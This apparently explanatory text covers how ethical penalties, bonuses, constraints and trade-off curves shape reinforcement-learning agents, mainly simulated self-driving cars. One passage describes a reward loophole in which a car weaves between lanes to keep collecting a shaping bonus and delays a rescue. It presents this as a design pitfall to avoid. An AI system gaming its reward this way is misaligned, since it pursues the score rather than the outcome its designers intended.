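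A rule's performance cost is undefined if no policy satisfies the rule. In a version of the merging task with an added risk of accidents, a rule modelled on the Golden Rule limited how much the car could worsen any other car's prospects. When the tolerance was below 0.5, no policy satisfied the rule, because in at least one state every available action put another car at too much risk. At 0.5 and above, the best permitted policy was to drive as if the rule did not exist, which had zero performance cost, so the car's designer would have had no intermediate cost to consider. Nashed and colleagues regard the failure to find a policy as useful because it gives developers a reason to question whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

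The maximum is also hard to interpret because the linear program fixes the policy only in states that the car can reach from its starting point. In other states every $\mu(s,a)$ is zero, so any action fits, and the value there could be needlessly low. A tolerance complicates the maximum further, because it covers the whole drive and the best way to use it depends on where the drive begins. It therefore makes sense to report both the difference at the start and the largest difference, and to name the state where the largest one occurs.

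### From the price to the loss of a trained agent

Researchers who train agents rarely know the best policies, so they compare the agents they have. The performance loss that they observe, measured from the start of an episode, then has three components:

$$\text{performance loss} = \psi_0 + e_{\text{ethical}} - e_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $\psi_0$ is the price at the start, $e_{\text{ethical}}$ is how far the ethically trained agent falls short of the best moral policy, and $e_{\text{ordinary}}$ is how far the ordinary agent falls short of the best policy overall. In the milk room with the language model as judge, the best moral policy needed no extra steps, so $\psi_0$ was zero and the six steps lost on Llama 3.1's advice were entirely due to error.

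The formula also shows why a small performance loss is weak evidence that the rule only slightly reduces the reward an agent can achieve. If the ordinary agent has learned its task poorly, its error lowers the measured loss, which can even be negative. The ethical agent's error can also be negative, if it breaks the rule and collects more reward than any obedient agent could. A performance loss is therefore hard to interpret without the number of violations.

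Slow learning is the easiest of these errors to detect. If the ethical agent is only learning more slowly, the gap will narrow as both agents continue to train, whereas a gap caused by the ethical behaviour itself will remain after both have stopped improving. Learning curves can also hide a lasting loss early in training. Knox and colleagues warn that a shaping reward may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can ever reach.

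An ethical agent may earn a lower task return than an agent trained only on the task because it was poorly tuned, and further training may not close the gap. A designer can check for this by trying other learning rates and ethical weights, with the same number of trials for both agents. If the ethical agent earns a higher task return under some setting with no more violations, at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable.

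A badly written rule is harder to find, because an exact calculation will reproduce the loss. Svegliato and colleagues' proactive virtue rule is an example. Their formal definition permits an action if it appears in at least one exemplary journey. Adding proactive journeys to the cautious ones should then give the car more options, so the loss should fall or stay the same. In their results, it rises on every journey. That makes sense only if the simulated car had to be both cautious and proactive, which is stricter than the definition. A mistake in a rule can also make the loss too low. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a rule that considers pedestrians but not wildlife, and recommend that the owner's manual disclose such limits.

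The task reward can be badly written too. Knox and colleagues class rewards for steering straight or staying in lane as shaping, because they encourage a style of driving instead of measuring its outcome. They point out that a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. The half point that Wu and Lin's car loses by leaving its lane is also shaping, and it doesn't measure a loss to anyone. If the reward measured only arrival times and crashes, the performance loss from a rescue would be the delay and any additional risk of a crash, and it could be larger or smaller than half a point.

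### Whether time saved by speeding counts

The simulated city results measure lost performance against a car that speeds at every opportunity. It is debatable whether a law-abiding car has lost anything. Passengers value the time they save whether or not they save it legally, but they had no right to the time that speeding would have saved.

Economists studying law enforcement have long disagreed about a similar question, whether to count the benefits that offenders lose as a cost. Elvik (2006), in *Are individual preferences always a legitimate basis for evaluating the costs*, examined four cases of traffic policing in Norway. Every type of enforcement became less cost-effective when the costs included these lost benefits. Elvik concludes that what offenders gain from breaking traffic law is not a legitimate benefit to society.

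Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, reviews the wider debate. Gary Becker's economic model treats crime as a harmful side effect of people's activities, so it subtracts the offender's gain from the victim's loss. George Stigler objected that there was no evidence that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder or arson. David Friedman replied that economists who divide people into the deserving and the undeserving have assumed their conclusion, since any rule against the undeserving will then look efficient. Steven Shavell distinguished between gains from enjoying a victim's suffering and gains such as reaching a destination on time, which he thought society more likely to count. The gain from speeding is plainly the second type.

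*Standing in cost-benefit analysis of road safety measures* (2013) argues that the time violators lose when police enforce an existing speed limit should not count as a cost, but the time drivers lose when the government lowers the limit should, because they were previously entitled to the higher speed. This distinction fits the simulated city well. On this view, the rule against hazardous states has no performance cost, because it only stops the car from speeding, while the rule against inconsiderate states does have one, because it slows the car below a speed that the law allows.

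In the table, the car that never speeds takes 14.55% longer than the unrestricted car on the first journey, and the car that also slows down for pedestrians takes 21.13% longer. Assuming both percentages compare journey times with the same baseline, the second car takes 1.2113 / 1.1455, or about 1.06, times as long as the first. The other two journeys give almost the same ratio. Measured against a law-abiding car, then, slowing down for pedestrians adds about 6% to the journey time, instead of 21% to 28%.

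Estimates of the cost of traffic congestion also depend on the reference point. Planetizen's *Is Traffic Speed Compliance A Congestion Cost?* criticises a well-known estimate that congestion costs the United States $121 billion, partly because it measures delay against the speed of free-flowing traffic. If that speed is above the legal limit, some of the measured delay comes from drivers obeying the law. Zerbe (2023) argues more generally in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty* that legal rights set the reference points from which cost-benefit analysts measure gains and losses.

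Friedman's objection still partly applies here. A designer who can choose any reference can make a rule appear to cause no loss of performance by including it in the reference. If the reference car already avoids highways, for instance, the measured loss from avoiding them is zero. The reference should therefore come from outside the designer's ethical framework, and existing traffic law is the obvious candidate for a car. The comparison with the unrestricted car is still useful because it shows how much time an owner could gain by switching the rule off, and that gain would tempt the owner equally whether or not it is legitimate.

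### Where collisions belong

Most of the measured performance loss can depend on whether collisions count as task failures or ethical violations. Wu and Lin count them as task failures, and by that measure the rescuing car that took its advice from Llama 3.1 lost about 23 points. If collisions count as ethical violations instead, the same car, driving the same way, loses only 3 points of performance and has one more violation.

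Avoiding crashes can reasonably be counted as either driving performance or ethical behaviour. A crash damages the car and usually ends the journey, so avoiding one is part of driving competently. But a crash can also injure people who never agreed to the risk, which is as clear an ethical wrong as any in these experiments. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a driving agent, EthicAR, whose ethical cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm to the car and to other road users. Its ordinary driving goals also include safety, so the same danger may be counted in both the ethical cost and the driving goals.

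The comparison in the simulated city leaves out collisions, which affects the measured performance loss from forbidding speeding. Suppose that speeding saves 90 seconds on a drive and that a crash is as bad as losing ten hours. If speeding raises the probability of a crash by more than 1 in 400, the expected loss from crashes exceeds the time saved. A car whose task reward included crashes would then avoid speeding anyway, and forbidding it to speed would not reduce its performance. The measured losses of 14.55% to 20.12% therefore depend on leaving crashes out.

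Counting collisions in both the task reward and the ethical reward creates a different problem. If Wu and Lin's car lost 20 points for a crash under each, it would accept up to eighty lane changes to avoid one crash, instead of forty. That might be a better policy, but readers couldn't see the trade-off from either weight alone. The double counting would also distort the evaluation, because an avoided crash would both reduce the performance loss and count as an ethical benefit meant to justify that loss.

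A reward can reasonably include two terms for the same danger. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) uses a reward that penalises anticipated risk, speeding and collisions separately, with weights of 1, 100 and 100. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a reward which penalises only collisions scores a near miss the same as safe driving, and a term for anticipated risk can correct this. Knox and colleagues treat redundant terms as a warning sign, not as proof that a reward is wrong. The designer still has to check that the risk and speeding penalties before a crash, added to the collision penalty, give the intended total.

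The overlap is less serious when one side is a penalty and the other a limit on the expected number of collisions, because only the stricter of the two affects the car's behaviour and their effects aren't added together. If the penalty alone keeps collisions below the limit, the limit has no effect. Otherwise, the limit determines how many collisions the car may have, and a somewhat higher penalty would not change the best policy.

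The simplest way to report results is to leave collisions out of both totals and list them in a separate column, next to journey time and other violations. Readers can then add collisions to whichever total they prefer without counting any crash twice.

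## How the size of a penalty or constraint decides behaviour

An agent that learns from a single reward has to weigh crashes against rescues, even though readers can look at the two separately. The ethical weight determines how much one counts against the other. The agent behaves as though the rule didn't exist if the weight is too low, and may sacrifice almost everything else to the rule, including things that matter more, if it is too high.

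### A bonus or penalty as a price

Wu and Lin's driving reward gives 0.5 for each step straight ahead and −20 for a collision. If an elderly person is in the next lane, and the car must change lanes once to pick the person up and once to return, it forfeits 1 point. If heavy traffic means the detour also raises the probability of a collision by 5 percentage points, the car loses another 0.05 × 20 = 1 point on average. The rescue then lowers the expected undiscounted task return by 2 points.

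If the designer adds a bonus $b$ for each rescue, a car with the best policy picks the person up when

$$b > 1 + 20\,\Delta p$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the probability of a collision. Here the threshold is 2. With a bonus of 1.9 the car leaves everyone in this situation behind, and with 2.1 it rescues everyone. Raising the bonus from 2.1 to 20 makes no further difference, because the car is already doing all it can.

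The exact size of the bonus matters again when situations vary. A bonus of 3 makes the car accept up to 10 additional percentage points of collision risk for a rescue, a bonus of 5 up to 20 percentage points, and a bonus of 11 up to 50. Above 21, the bonus outweighs even a certain collision, because two lane changes and a crash together reduce the reward by 21. A designer who chose 25 to be safe would therefore have built a car that will crash to rescue one person. It's easier to decide how much collision risk a rescue justifies and calculate the bonus from that than to choose the bonus directly.

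A penalty for driving past the person has the same threshold as a bonus for rescuing them, because only the difference in score between rescuing and driving past affects the choice. The bonus and the penalty can lead to different behaviour when the car can influence whether it meets anyone. With a bonus of 3, the car gains 1 point from each rescue, so it has a reason to look for people in trouble. With a penalty of 3, it loses 2 points for every person it rescues and 3 for every person it passes. If it can reach an empty road by making three lane changes, which cost 1.5 points in total, it loses less by doing so than by meeting even one person.

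A driving agent will also accept a speeding penalty if the time saved is worth more. Abouelazm and colleagues found that none of the driving papers they reviewed strictly enforces speed limits. The rewards instead penalise a car according to how far it exceeds the limit. Suppose that each mile per hour above the limit saves time worth 0.1 points. A penalty of more than 0.1 points per mile per hour then stops the speeding altogether. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, however, some speeding is always worthwhile, because the penalty for a small enough excess is less than the value of the time saved. With a penalty of 0.01 times the square, the best policy is to drive 5 mph over the limit. Making the penalty ten times higher reduces this to 0.5 mph.

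These thresholds apply to a car that has found the best policy, but a trained car works from estimates. With a bonus of 2.1, the rescue in the example is better than driving on by only 0.1 points, and an error of half a percentage point in the estimated collision risk cancels that advantage. A designer would therefore need a bonus some way above the threshold.

### The smallest weight that is enough

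One line of arithmetic gives the threshold in the rescue example. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) calculate such a threshold for a whole decision problem in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Their method, *ethical embedding*, finds the smallest ethical weight at which every optimal policy is ethical.

The designer writes the task reward $R_0$ and the ethical reward separately. The ethical reward has a normative part $R_N$, which subtracts a point for each breach of a norm, and an evaluative part $R_E$, which adds up to a point for a praiseworthy act. The agent then learns from

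$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

where $w_e$ is the ethical weight. A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. The aim is for the agent to learn the ethical policy with the highest task return, which is the best moral policy in the definition of the price of morality.

One example is a small grid game about civility. Two agents walk to their destinations, and rubbish blocks the learning agent's way. The learning agent can throw the rubbish aside at once, but half the time the other agent stands still on the first step and would be hit. Taking the rubbish to a bin is safe but slower. The task reward is −1 per step and 20 for arriving. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. The task and ethical values below include a discount factor of 0.7, and the number of steps follows from them.

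| Policy | Steps | Task value | Ethical value | Best for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside at once | 4 | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Hits nobody, but doesn't always use the bin | 5 or 6 | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 6 | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The calculation has three steps. An algorithm first finds the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights. In this game the hull contains the three policies in the table. The method then picks out the two with the highest ethical values. Finally, it finds the weight at which the most ethical policy draws level with the runner-up:

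$$w_e = \frac{1.43 - 0.59}{0.24 - 0.12} = 7$$

Any weight above 7 makes the ethical policy the best one. Only the runner-up needs checking, because the best policy on the hull becomes steadily more ethical as the weight rises, and the runner-up is the last one before the ethical policy. With a weight of 7.1, the agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 practice episodes. At that weight, though, the ethical policy is better than the runner-up by only 0.012 points. A neural network in traffic probably couldn't detect so small a difference, even though a tabular learner in a tiny game can.

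The weight of 7 has no meaning outside this game. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses the same game with ethical rewards of 10 and −10, and the smallest weight there is 0.7. A weight of 7 therefore doesn't show that civility is a more demanding rule than one with a weight of 3.56 in a different task, such as one set on a bridge.

Discounting also raises the weight needed to make the ethical policy the best one. The agent reaches the bin on its fifth step, when a full point of praise is discounted to 0.24. Without discounting, the same three policies have task returns of 17, 15.5 and 15 and ethical values of −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the ethical policy is the best at any weight above 1.33. Discounting changes the performance loss even more, from 2 out of 17 (12%) to 4.08 out of 4.67 (87%), although the ethical agent arrives two steps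 later in either case.

### When no weight is enough

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the decision problem is finite and at least one policy is ethical. An unethical policy has a lower ethical value than an ethical one in some state, so a large enough weight makes it the worse choice there, however well it does at the task. A finite problem has finitely many policies that fix one action for each state, so one of the unethical policies needs the largest weight to rule it out, and any weight above that rules out the others too. The ethical policies that remain tie on ethical value, so the agent picks the one with the highest task return.

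The assumption that an ethical policy exists is a strong one, because the policy must be best on both norms and praise. Suppose a designer sets a norm against causing collisions and gives praise for rescues. In the example above, the car can earn the praise only by raising its collision risk by 5 percentage points. No policy has both the fewest expected breaches and the most rescues, so no ethical policy exists and no weight can produce one. The combined reward would still have a best policy, but that policy would be a compromise that depends on how the designer scaled the two parts.

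Whether the agent has a finite number of policies also matters. A car that can choose any speed has infinitely many, and under the squared speeding penalty it will drive slightly above the limit at any finite weight.

Even a sufficient weight may be a bad choice. If collisions stay in the task reward and a rescue can require a certain crash, the smallest sufficient bonus is 21. Ethical embedding gives the ethical objective absolute priority, so it suits rules that nothing in the task could justify breaking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to buy something that it must never steal. The method doesn't suit rescues, because a sensible driver would weigh them against the danger to others.

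### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Some shaping rewards have no effect on the best policy at any weight. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that this holds for *potential-based shaping*, in which the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and rewards each move by the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, the terms in these rewards cancel in pairs. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ on the first step and $\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)]$ on the second, so the terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ disappear. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Every policy starts in the same state and so receives the same total from these rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

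Suppose the car's state has a potential of 3 whenever an elderly person is ahead in its lane, and there is no discounting. The car gains 3 points when it enters the person's lane. It loses them when it picks the person up, because nobody is then ahead, or when it leaves the lane. The shaping rewards add up to zero whether the car rescues the person or drives past, so the best policy is still to drive past. Raising the potential from 3 to 300 wouldn't change this.

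A shaping reward that makes an optimal agent more ethical must therefore leave a lasting difference in total reward between obeying the rule and breaking it, as a bonus per rescue does. Wu and Lin's ethics shaping also rewards actions without taking the reward back later. Once a rescue bonus has made rescuing the best policy, potential-based shaping can still help the agent discover that policy sooner, for example through a potential that rises as the car approaches the person. This reduces the performance loss from poor learning without changing the price of morality.

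If shaping rewards don't cancel out, the agent may be able to collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose the designer keeps the 3 points for entering the person's lane but drops the deduction for leaving it. The car can then weave in and out, earning 3 points for every two lane changes, whereas two steps straight ahead earn 1. Picking the person up ends the bonuses, so the car scores highest by putting off the rescue and weaving for as long as it can. A bonus for each completed rescue is safer, as long as the car can't set people down and pick them up again.

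Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues worry about a related problem, an agent that accumulates praiseworthy acts while ignoring norms. They present splitting the reward into normative and evaluative parts as the way to avoid it, but the split isn't enough by itself because the agent still learns from the sum. If each praiseworthy act earns a point and each breach loses one, two praiseworthy acts outweigh a breach. The method prevents this by assuming that some policy earns the most praise possible without breaching any norms, so breaking a norm never gains anything.

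Penalty weights become harder to tune as requirements are added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three further requirements, such as staying out of lava. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, which gives 343 combinations for three requirements. With each added requirement, a smaller share of the combinations produced an agent that reached the goal and met every requirement.

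### Setting a limit instead of a price

The alternative is to state how many violations are acceptable and let an algorithm find the price. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) has the usual states, actions and rewards, together with a separate count of violations and a violation budget $d$. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected task return and $J_C$ the expected number of violations. The designer has to decide what belongs on each side. In the driving simulation of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), the reward covers reaching the goal and the driver's preferences about speed and heading, while separate cost functions limit events such as driving too fast or leaving the road.

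The usual way to train such an agent is to turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust the penalty during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the combined objective, the Lagrangian, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as a penalty per violation. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and the algorithm then updates λ:

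$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where η sets the size of the step. Too many violations push the penalty up, and fewer than the budget allows bring it down.

Suppose that every drive includes one elderly person whose rescue loses the car 2 points, as in the first example, and that the designer allows an average of 0.25 people left behind per drive. Let λ start at 0 and η be 0.5. At first the car leaves everyone behind, which exceeds the limit by 0.75, so λ rises by 0.375 at each update. After six updates λ is 2.25, which is above 2, and the car starts to rescue everyone. It is now 0.25 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.125 at each update. After three more updates λ is 1.875 and the car leaves everyone behind again (if it still rescues people when λ is exactly 2). The cycle then repeats, with three policies that rescue everyone followed by one that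 rescues nobody. The average over the cycle is exactly 0.25 people left behind per drive, but no single policy in it has that average.

A policy that meets the limit exactly would rescue people in three out of four drives, chosen at random. It loses 1.5 points per drive compared with a car that ignores the rule. If the designer raises the budget from 0.25 to 0.35, the loss falls to 1.3. The car gains 0.2 points for 0.1 more violations, or 2 points per violation, which is also the value λ was oscillating around. At the solution, the multiplier measures how much return the agent gains per extra violation when the designer loosens the budget slightly, or loses per violation when the designer tightens it.

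A car trained with a fixed bonus and a car trained with a fixed limit behave differently when conditions change. Suppose that in rush hour a rescue raises the collision risk by 15 percentage points instead of 5, which loses the car 4 points. A car with a bonus of 3 rescued everyone before and now rescues nobody. A car with a limit of 0.25 on missed rescues still rescues three people in four, but its multiplier rises to 4 and it loses 3 points per drive. The bonus is better if the designer has carefully judged a rescue to be worth 3 points, and the limit is better if meeting it is an obligation.

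### Arguments for limits and against them

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning researchers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints, partly because a fixed penalty may miss the right solution. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and π/2, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit. No penalty coefficient gives the best solution within the limit. If the coefficient is below 1, the solution has $\sin x = 1$ and breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the solution has $\sin x = 0$, which complies far more than necessary and gives the worst possible result on the task.

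The rescuing car shows the same jump, from rescuing nobody to rescuing everyone. This is less serious in a finite decision problem, because a randomised policy can produce the results in between. But a fixed penalty still doesn't single out the randomised policy that fits the budget. When the penalty is exactly 2, rescuing and driving on are equally good, so every mixture of the two is equally good as well.

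Ramirez and colleagues also compared the methods in an experiment on classifying data into two classes, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, 15 brought the average within a percentage point of the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came closest to it. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked. The experiment shows that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty coefficient, but it did not involve an agent acting over time.

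Their third argument, which seems the strongest for ethical rules, is about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a rule but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 0.25 to 0.5 people left behind is a visible decision that others can challenge.

However, they accept that penalties suit soft preferences, for which any sharp limit would be arbitrary. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate, as λ does above, and that an agent may satisfy a limit in training but exceed it in use. Damping the updates of λ reduces the oscillation but adds settings to tune. Early training also matters for an agent that learns on real roads. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the agent may break the limit while λ is still too small, and that starting with too large a λ slows learning. Constrained policy optimisation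 instead keeps every intermediate policy close to the limit, but it needs reliable estimates of the violations that each change will cause.

A limit on the average also doesn't determine who is affected by the violations. If half the people in the example each reduce the car's score by 2 points and the other half by 6, a car with a budget of 0.25 saves the most points by leaving behind only people from the second half. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a single multiplier pools risk over all states and so can't guarantee safety in any particular one. It proposes using a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, though this can make the oscillation worse.

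### Absolute rules, rankings and rules nobody can follow

A *hard constraint* allows no violations. In a CMDP this means setting $d$ to zero. The number of violations can't be negative, so an average of zero means no episode has any. Svegliato and colleagues' ban on hazardous states is a hard constraint. They could enforce it exactly, since they computed the policy from a known model. With the Lagrangian update, λ can rise but never fall when the budget is zero. An agent that sometimes tries random actions will keep breaking the rule, so λ keeps growing even when a compliant policy exists.

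*Lexicographic ordering* ranks the objectives instead. The agent finds the policies that do best on the first objective, then picks the one among them that does best on the second. If the task comes first, ethics only breaks ties between policies that are equally good at the task, so the agent loses no performance and follows the ethical rule only as far as it can without reducing task return. If ethics comes first, the agent gives up any amount of task return for the smallest ethical improvement. Ethical embedding builds this same ethics-first priority into a single reward.

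Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues remark that constrained MDPs can't express an ordering of objectives. This is true of a single constrained problem whose limit is chosen in advance, but a designer can enforce an ordering in two stages, by first finding the lowest achievable number of violations and then using that number as the limit.

The table compares the approaches for a car that meets one elderly person on every drive. Each column assumes that all rescues are alike.

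| Instruction | Rescue loses 2 points | Rescue loses 21 points | Rescue is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 5 per rescue | Rescues everyone | Drives on | Drives on |
| At most 0.25 people left behind per drive | Rescues three in four | Rescues three in four | No policy complies |
| Leave nobody behind | Rescues everyone | Rescues everyone | No policy complies |
| Rescue as many as possible, then maximise task return | Rescues everyone | Rescues everyone | Drives on |

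When no policy can satisfy a rule, as with the strict Golden Rule in the merging task, an exact solver finds no solution. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. Its developer may then change the model or the ethical information behind the rule, if that is safe. The Lagrangian method gives a less direct warning. Violations stay above the budget, so the multiplier λ keeps rising, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful sign that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. A penalty or a ranking gives no warning, because there is always a best policy under either.

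A ranking of norms works better for a car already on the road, though, because the car has to do something and the ranking picks the least bad option. *HAVA* (2025) describes a simulated car at a road junction that ranks its norms and breaks social ones before safety or legal ones. A car that followed only the safety and legal norms accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting and finished in 150 time steps, whereas human drivers took 217 to 225. When the car also followed social norms learned from data, it took about 200 steps under two settings of one parameter and 225 under a third, so that parameter still had to be tuned even with the norms ranked.

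A strict ranking also rules out actions that add even a small risk to a higher-ranked goal. If avoiding collisions comes first, the car won't attempt a rescue that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. Designers usually have to allow some tolerance at each level, which is effectively a budget.

### Seven experts and one set of driving rules

Svegliato and colleagues tested whether people find constraints easier to use than penalties. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. Each received the model of the simulated city and had to make a car drive to the office under the same rules. On average, the car could drive above the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per journey. It could never drive above the limit in heavy traffic.

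Every expert did this in two tasks, in random order. In one they edited the reward function, and in the other they set the penalties and the tolerance in the framework of prima facie duties.

When experts stated constraints, every resulting policy was as fast as the rules allowed and had exactly one violation, which is optimal because the permitted violation saves time. When they edited rewards instead, most policies either went faster with more than the one permitted violation or had less than one and were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average to state the constraints and 45 to edit the rewards.

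The pattern of errors is what we would expect from the price example. A slightly larger penalty can make a car go from speeding wherever that increases its total reward to not speeding at all, so there may be no penalty that produces an average of exactly one violation. The reward also had to work for journeys from every starting point in the city, and a penalty that results in one violation on a short journey may result in three on a long one.

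However, the comparison favoured constraints in one respect, because the researchers phrased the requirement as a limit on expected violations, which the duties framework can take almost word for word. Had they asked for a car that breaks a rule only when this saves at least 30 seconds, the experts could have written that into the reward at once, but would have had to find the matching tolerance for the constraint by trial and error. The study therefore shows that a limit is easier to implement as a constraint than as a penalty. It does not show whether developers would start from limits or from penalties in their own work.

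The averages are also rough because there were only seven participants. Svegliato and colleagues report no significance test and no spread for the times, so one or two very slow attempts at editing rewards could account for much of the 21-minute difference. A simple sign test would reach the conventional 5% level only if all seven experts had been faster with constraints. If six had been, a result at least that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The policies are stronger evidence, because those made with constraints always succeeded and those made with rewards often failed. But each expert produced policies for many starting points, so these aren't independent observations. The perfect compliance also depended on an exact solver, and a trained agent with the same constraints could still have failed to meet the limit.

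Reward design is laborious for experts in other studies too. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds of revision. The researchers checked the resulting behaviour against seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They could have made these criteria hard constraints but deliberately kept them out of the reward. The study therefore compares ways of improving a reward and can't confirm that constraints would have worked better.

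## Trade-off curves and the episodes that averages hide

The experts who wrote rules for the simulated city car knew in advance how many violations to allow. Most designers have to choose that limit themselves, so they need to know how much task return the agent can earn at each possible limit, which a trade-off curve shows.

### Dominated policies and the curve

Suppose a designer has five policies for the rescuing car, and each policy leaves a fixed number of people behind on every drive. The last three columns show each policy's score with a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points per person left behind.

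| Policy | Task return | People left behind | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 46 | 38 | 34 |
| B | 47 | 2 | 45 | 41 | 39 |
| C | 42 | 1 | 41 | 39 | 38 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 41 | 3 | 38 | 32 | 29 |

B has a higher return than E and leaves fewer people behind, so nobody should choose E. In the terms of *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), B *dominates* E, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B, C and D, form the *trade-off curve*, or Pareto frontier.

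The choice among those four depends on how much a rescue is worth, which the designer can't read off the curve. The curve does show that going from A to B loses 3 points and saves two people, while going from B to D loses 7 points and saves two more. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends showing people such a set of options. Wind farm operators, for example, have to balance power output against turbine wear. They often set the weighting from experience, but would do better to compare several control strategies first.

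### What a sweep of weights misses

Researchers usually trace the curve by training one agent for each of several ethical weights. With the five policies above, A is the best when the penalty is below 1.5, B when it is between 1.5 and 3.5, and D when it is higher. C is never the best, because it beats B only when the penalty is above 5 and beats D only when the penalty is below 2.

The reason is clearer on a graph with people left behind on the horizontal axis and task return on the vertical axis. At one person left behind, a straight line from D to B is at 43.5, and C lies below it at 42. The policies on the upper edge, A, B and D, make up the convex hull, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used to find the smallest sufficient ethical weight. A weighted sum always has its maximum on the hull, so a sweep of weights misses any undominated policy below it, however finely the designer spaces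 the weights.

Someone may well want the policy that the sweep skips. The 2014 survey describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with a little of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. But if that site holds too little of each mineral, no pair of prices makes it the best choice.

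*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same gap in experiments with multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) in small, discrete environments. With 11 settings of the weights, linear sums failed to find solutions in the dips of the curve. The Chebyshev function, a non-linear score, found several of them but still missed part of the curve. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated values while it learns, found most of the solutions.

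The Chebyshev function scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is 50 points with nobody left behind, and each person left behind counts as 6 points, the largest shortfall is 24 for A, 12 for B, 10 for D and 8 for C, so C scores best. In theory, the function can select any policy on the curve, given the right weights for that policy. The experiments suggest that finding those weights and training an agent with them is harder.

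Randomising is a simpler way to fill the gap. A car that follows B on half its drives and D on the other half has an average return of 43.5 and leaves an average of one person behind. This mixture dominates C. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the achievable averages form a convex set, so every point on the curve can be recovered with some linear weighting. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing work for drones, notes that discrete choices leave points that no weighting can reach. The two claims are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that the first holds only if policies may choose at random.

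Even with randomising allowed, no penalty singles out one mixture of B and D, so the designer still has to choose the proportions. Randomising can also be objectionable in itself, as in the 2014 survey's example of a doctor who flips a coin to decide on a patient's treatment. A designer could avoid randomising by using B and D on alternate drives, which gives the same averages. But then the car leaves two people behind on every second drive, whereas C never leaves more than one. The mixture is better than C only for someone who cares about nothing except the averages.

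### A measured curve from text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu et al., 2025) measured a trade-off between reward and ethical conduct in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games. The player reads a description of each scene and picks an action from a list. The games' labels mark actions that involve deception, theft, killing and other violations. Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to make a trained agent more ethical without retraining it.

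They selected ten games and trained an agent for each one to collect as many game points as possible. Separately, they trained classifiers, small language models that estimate from the text whether an action involves a certain kind of violation. During play they combined the two:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

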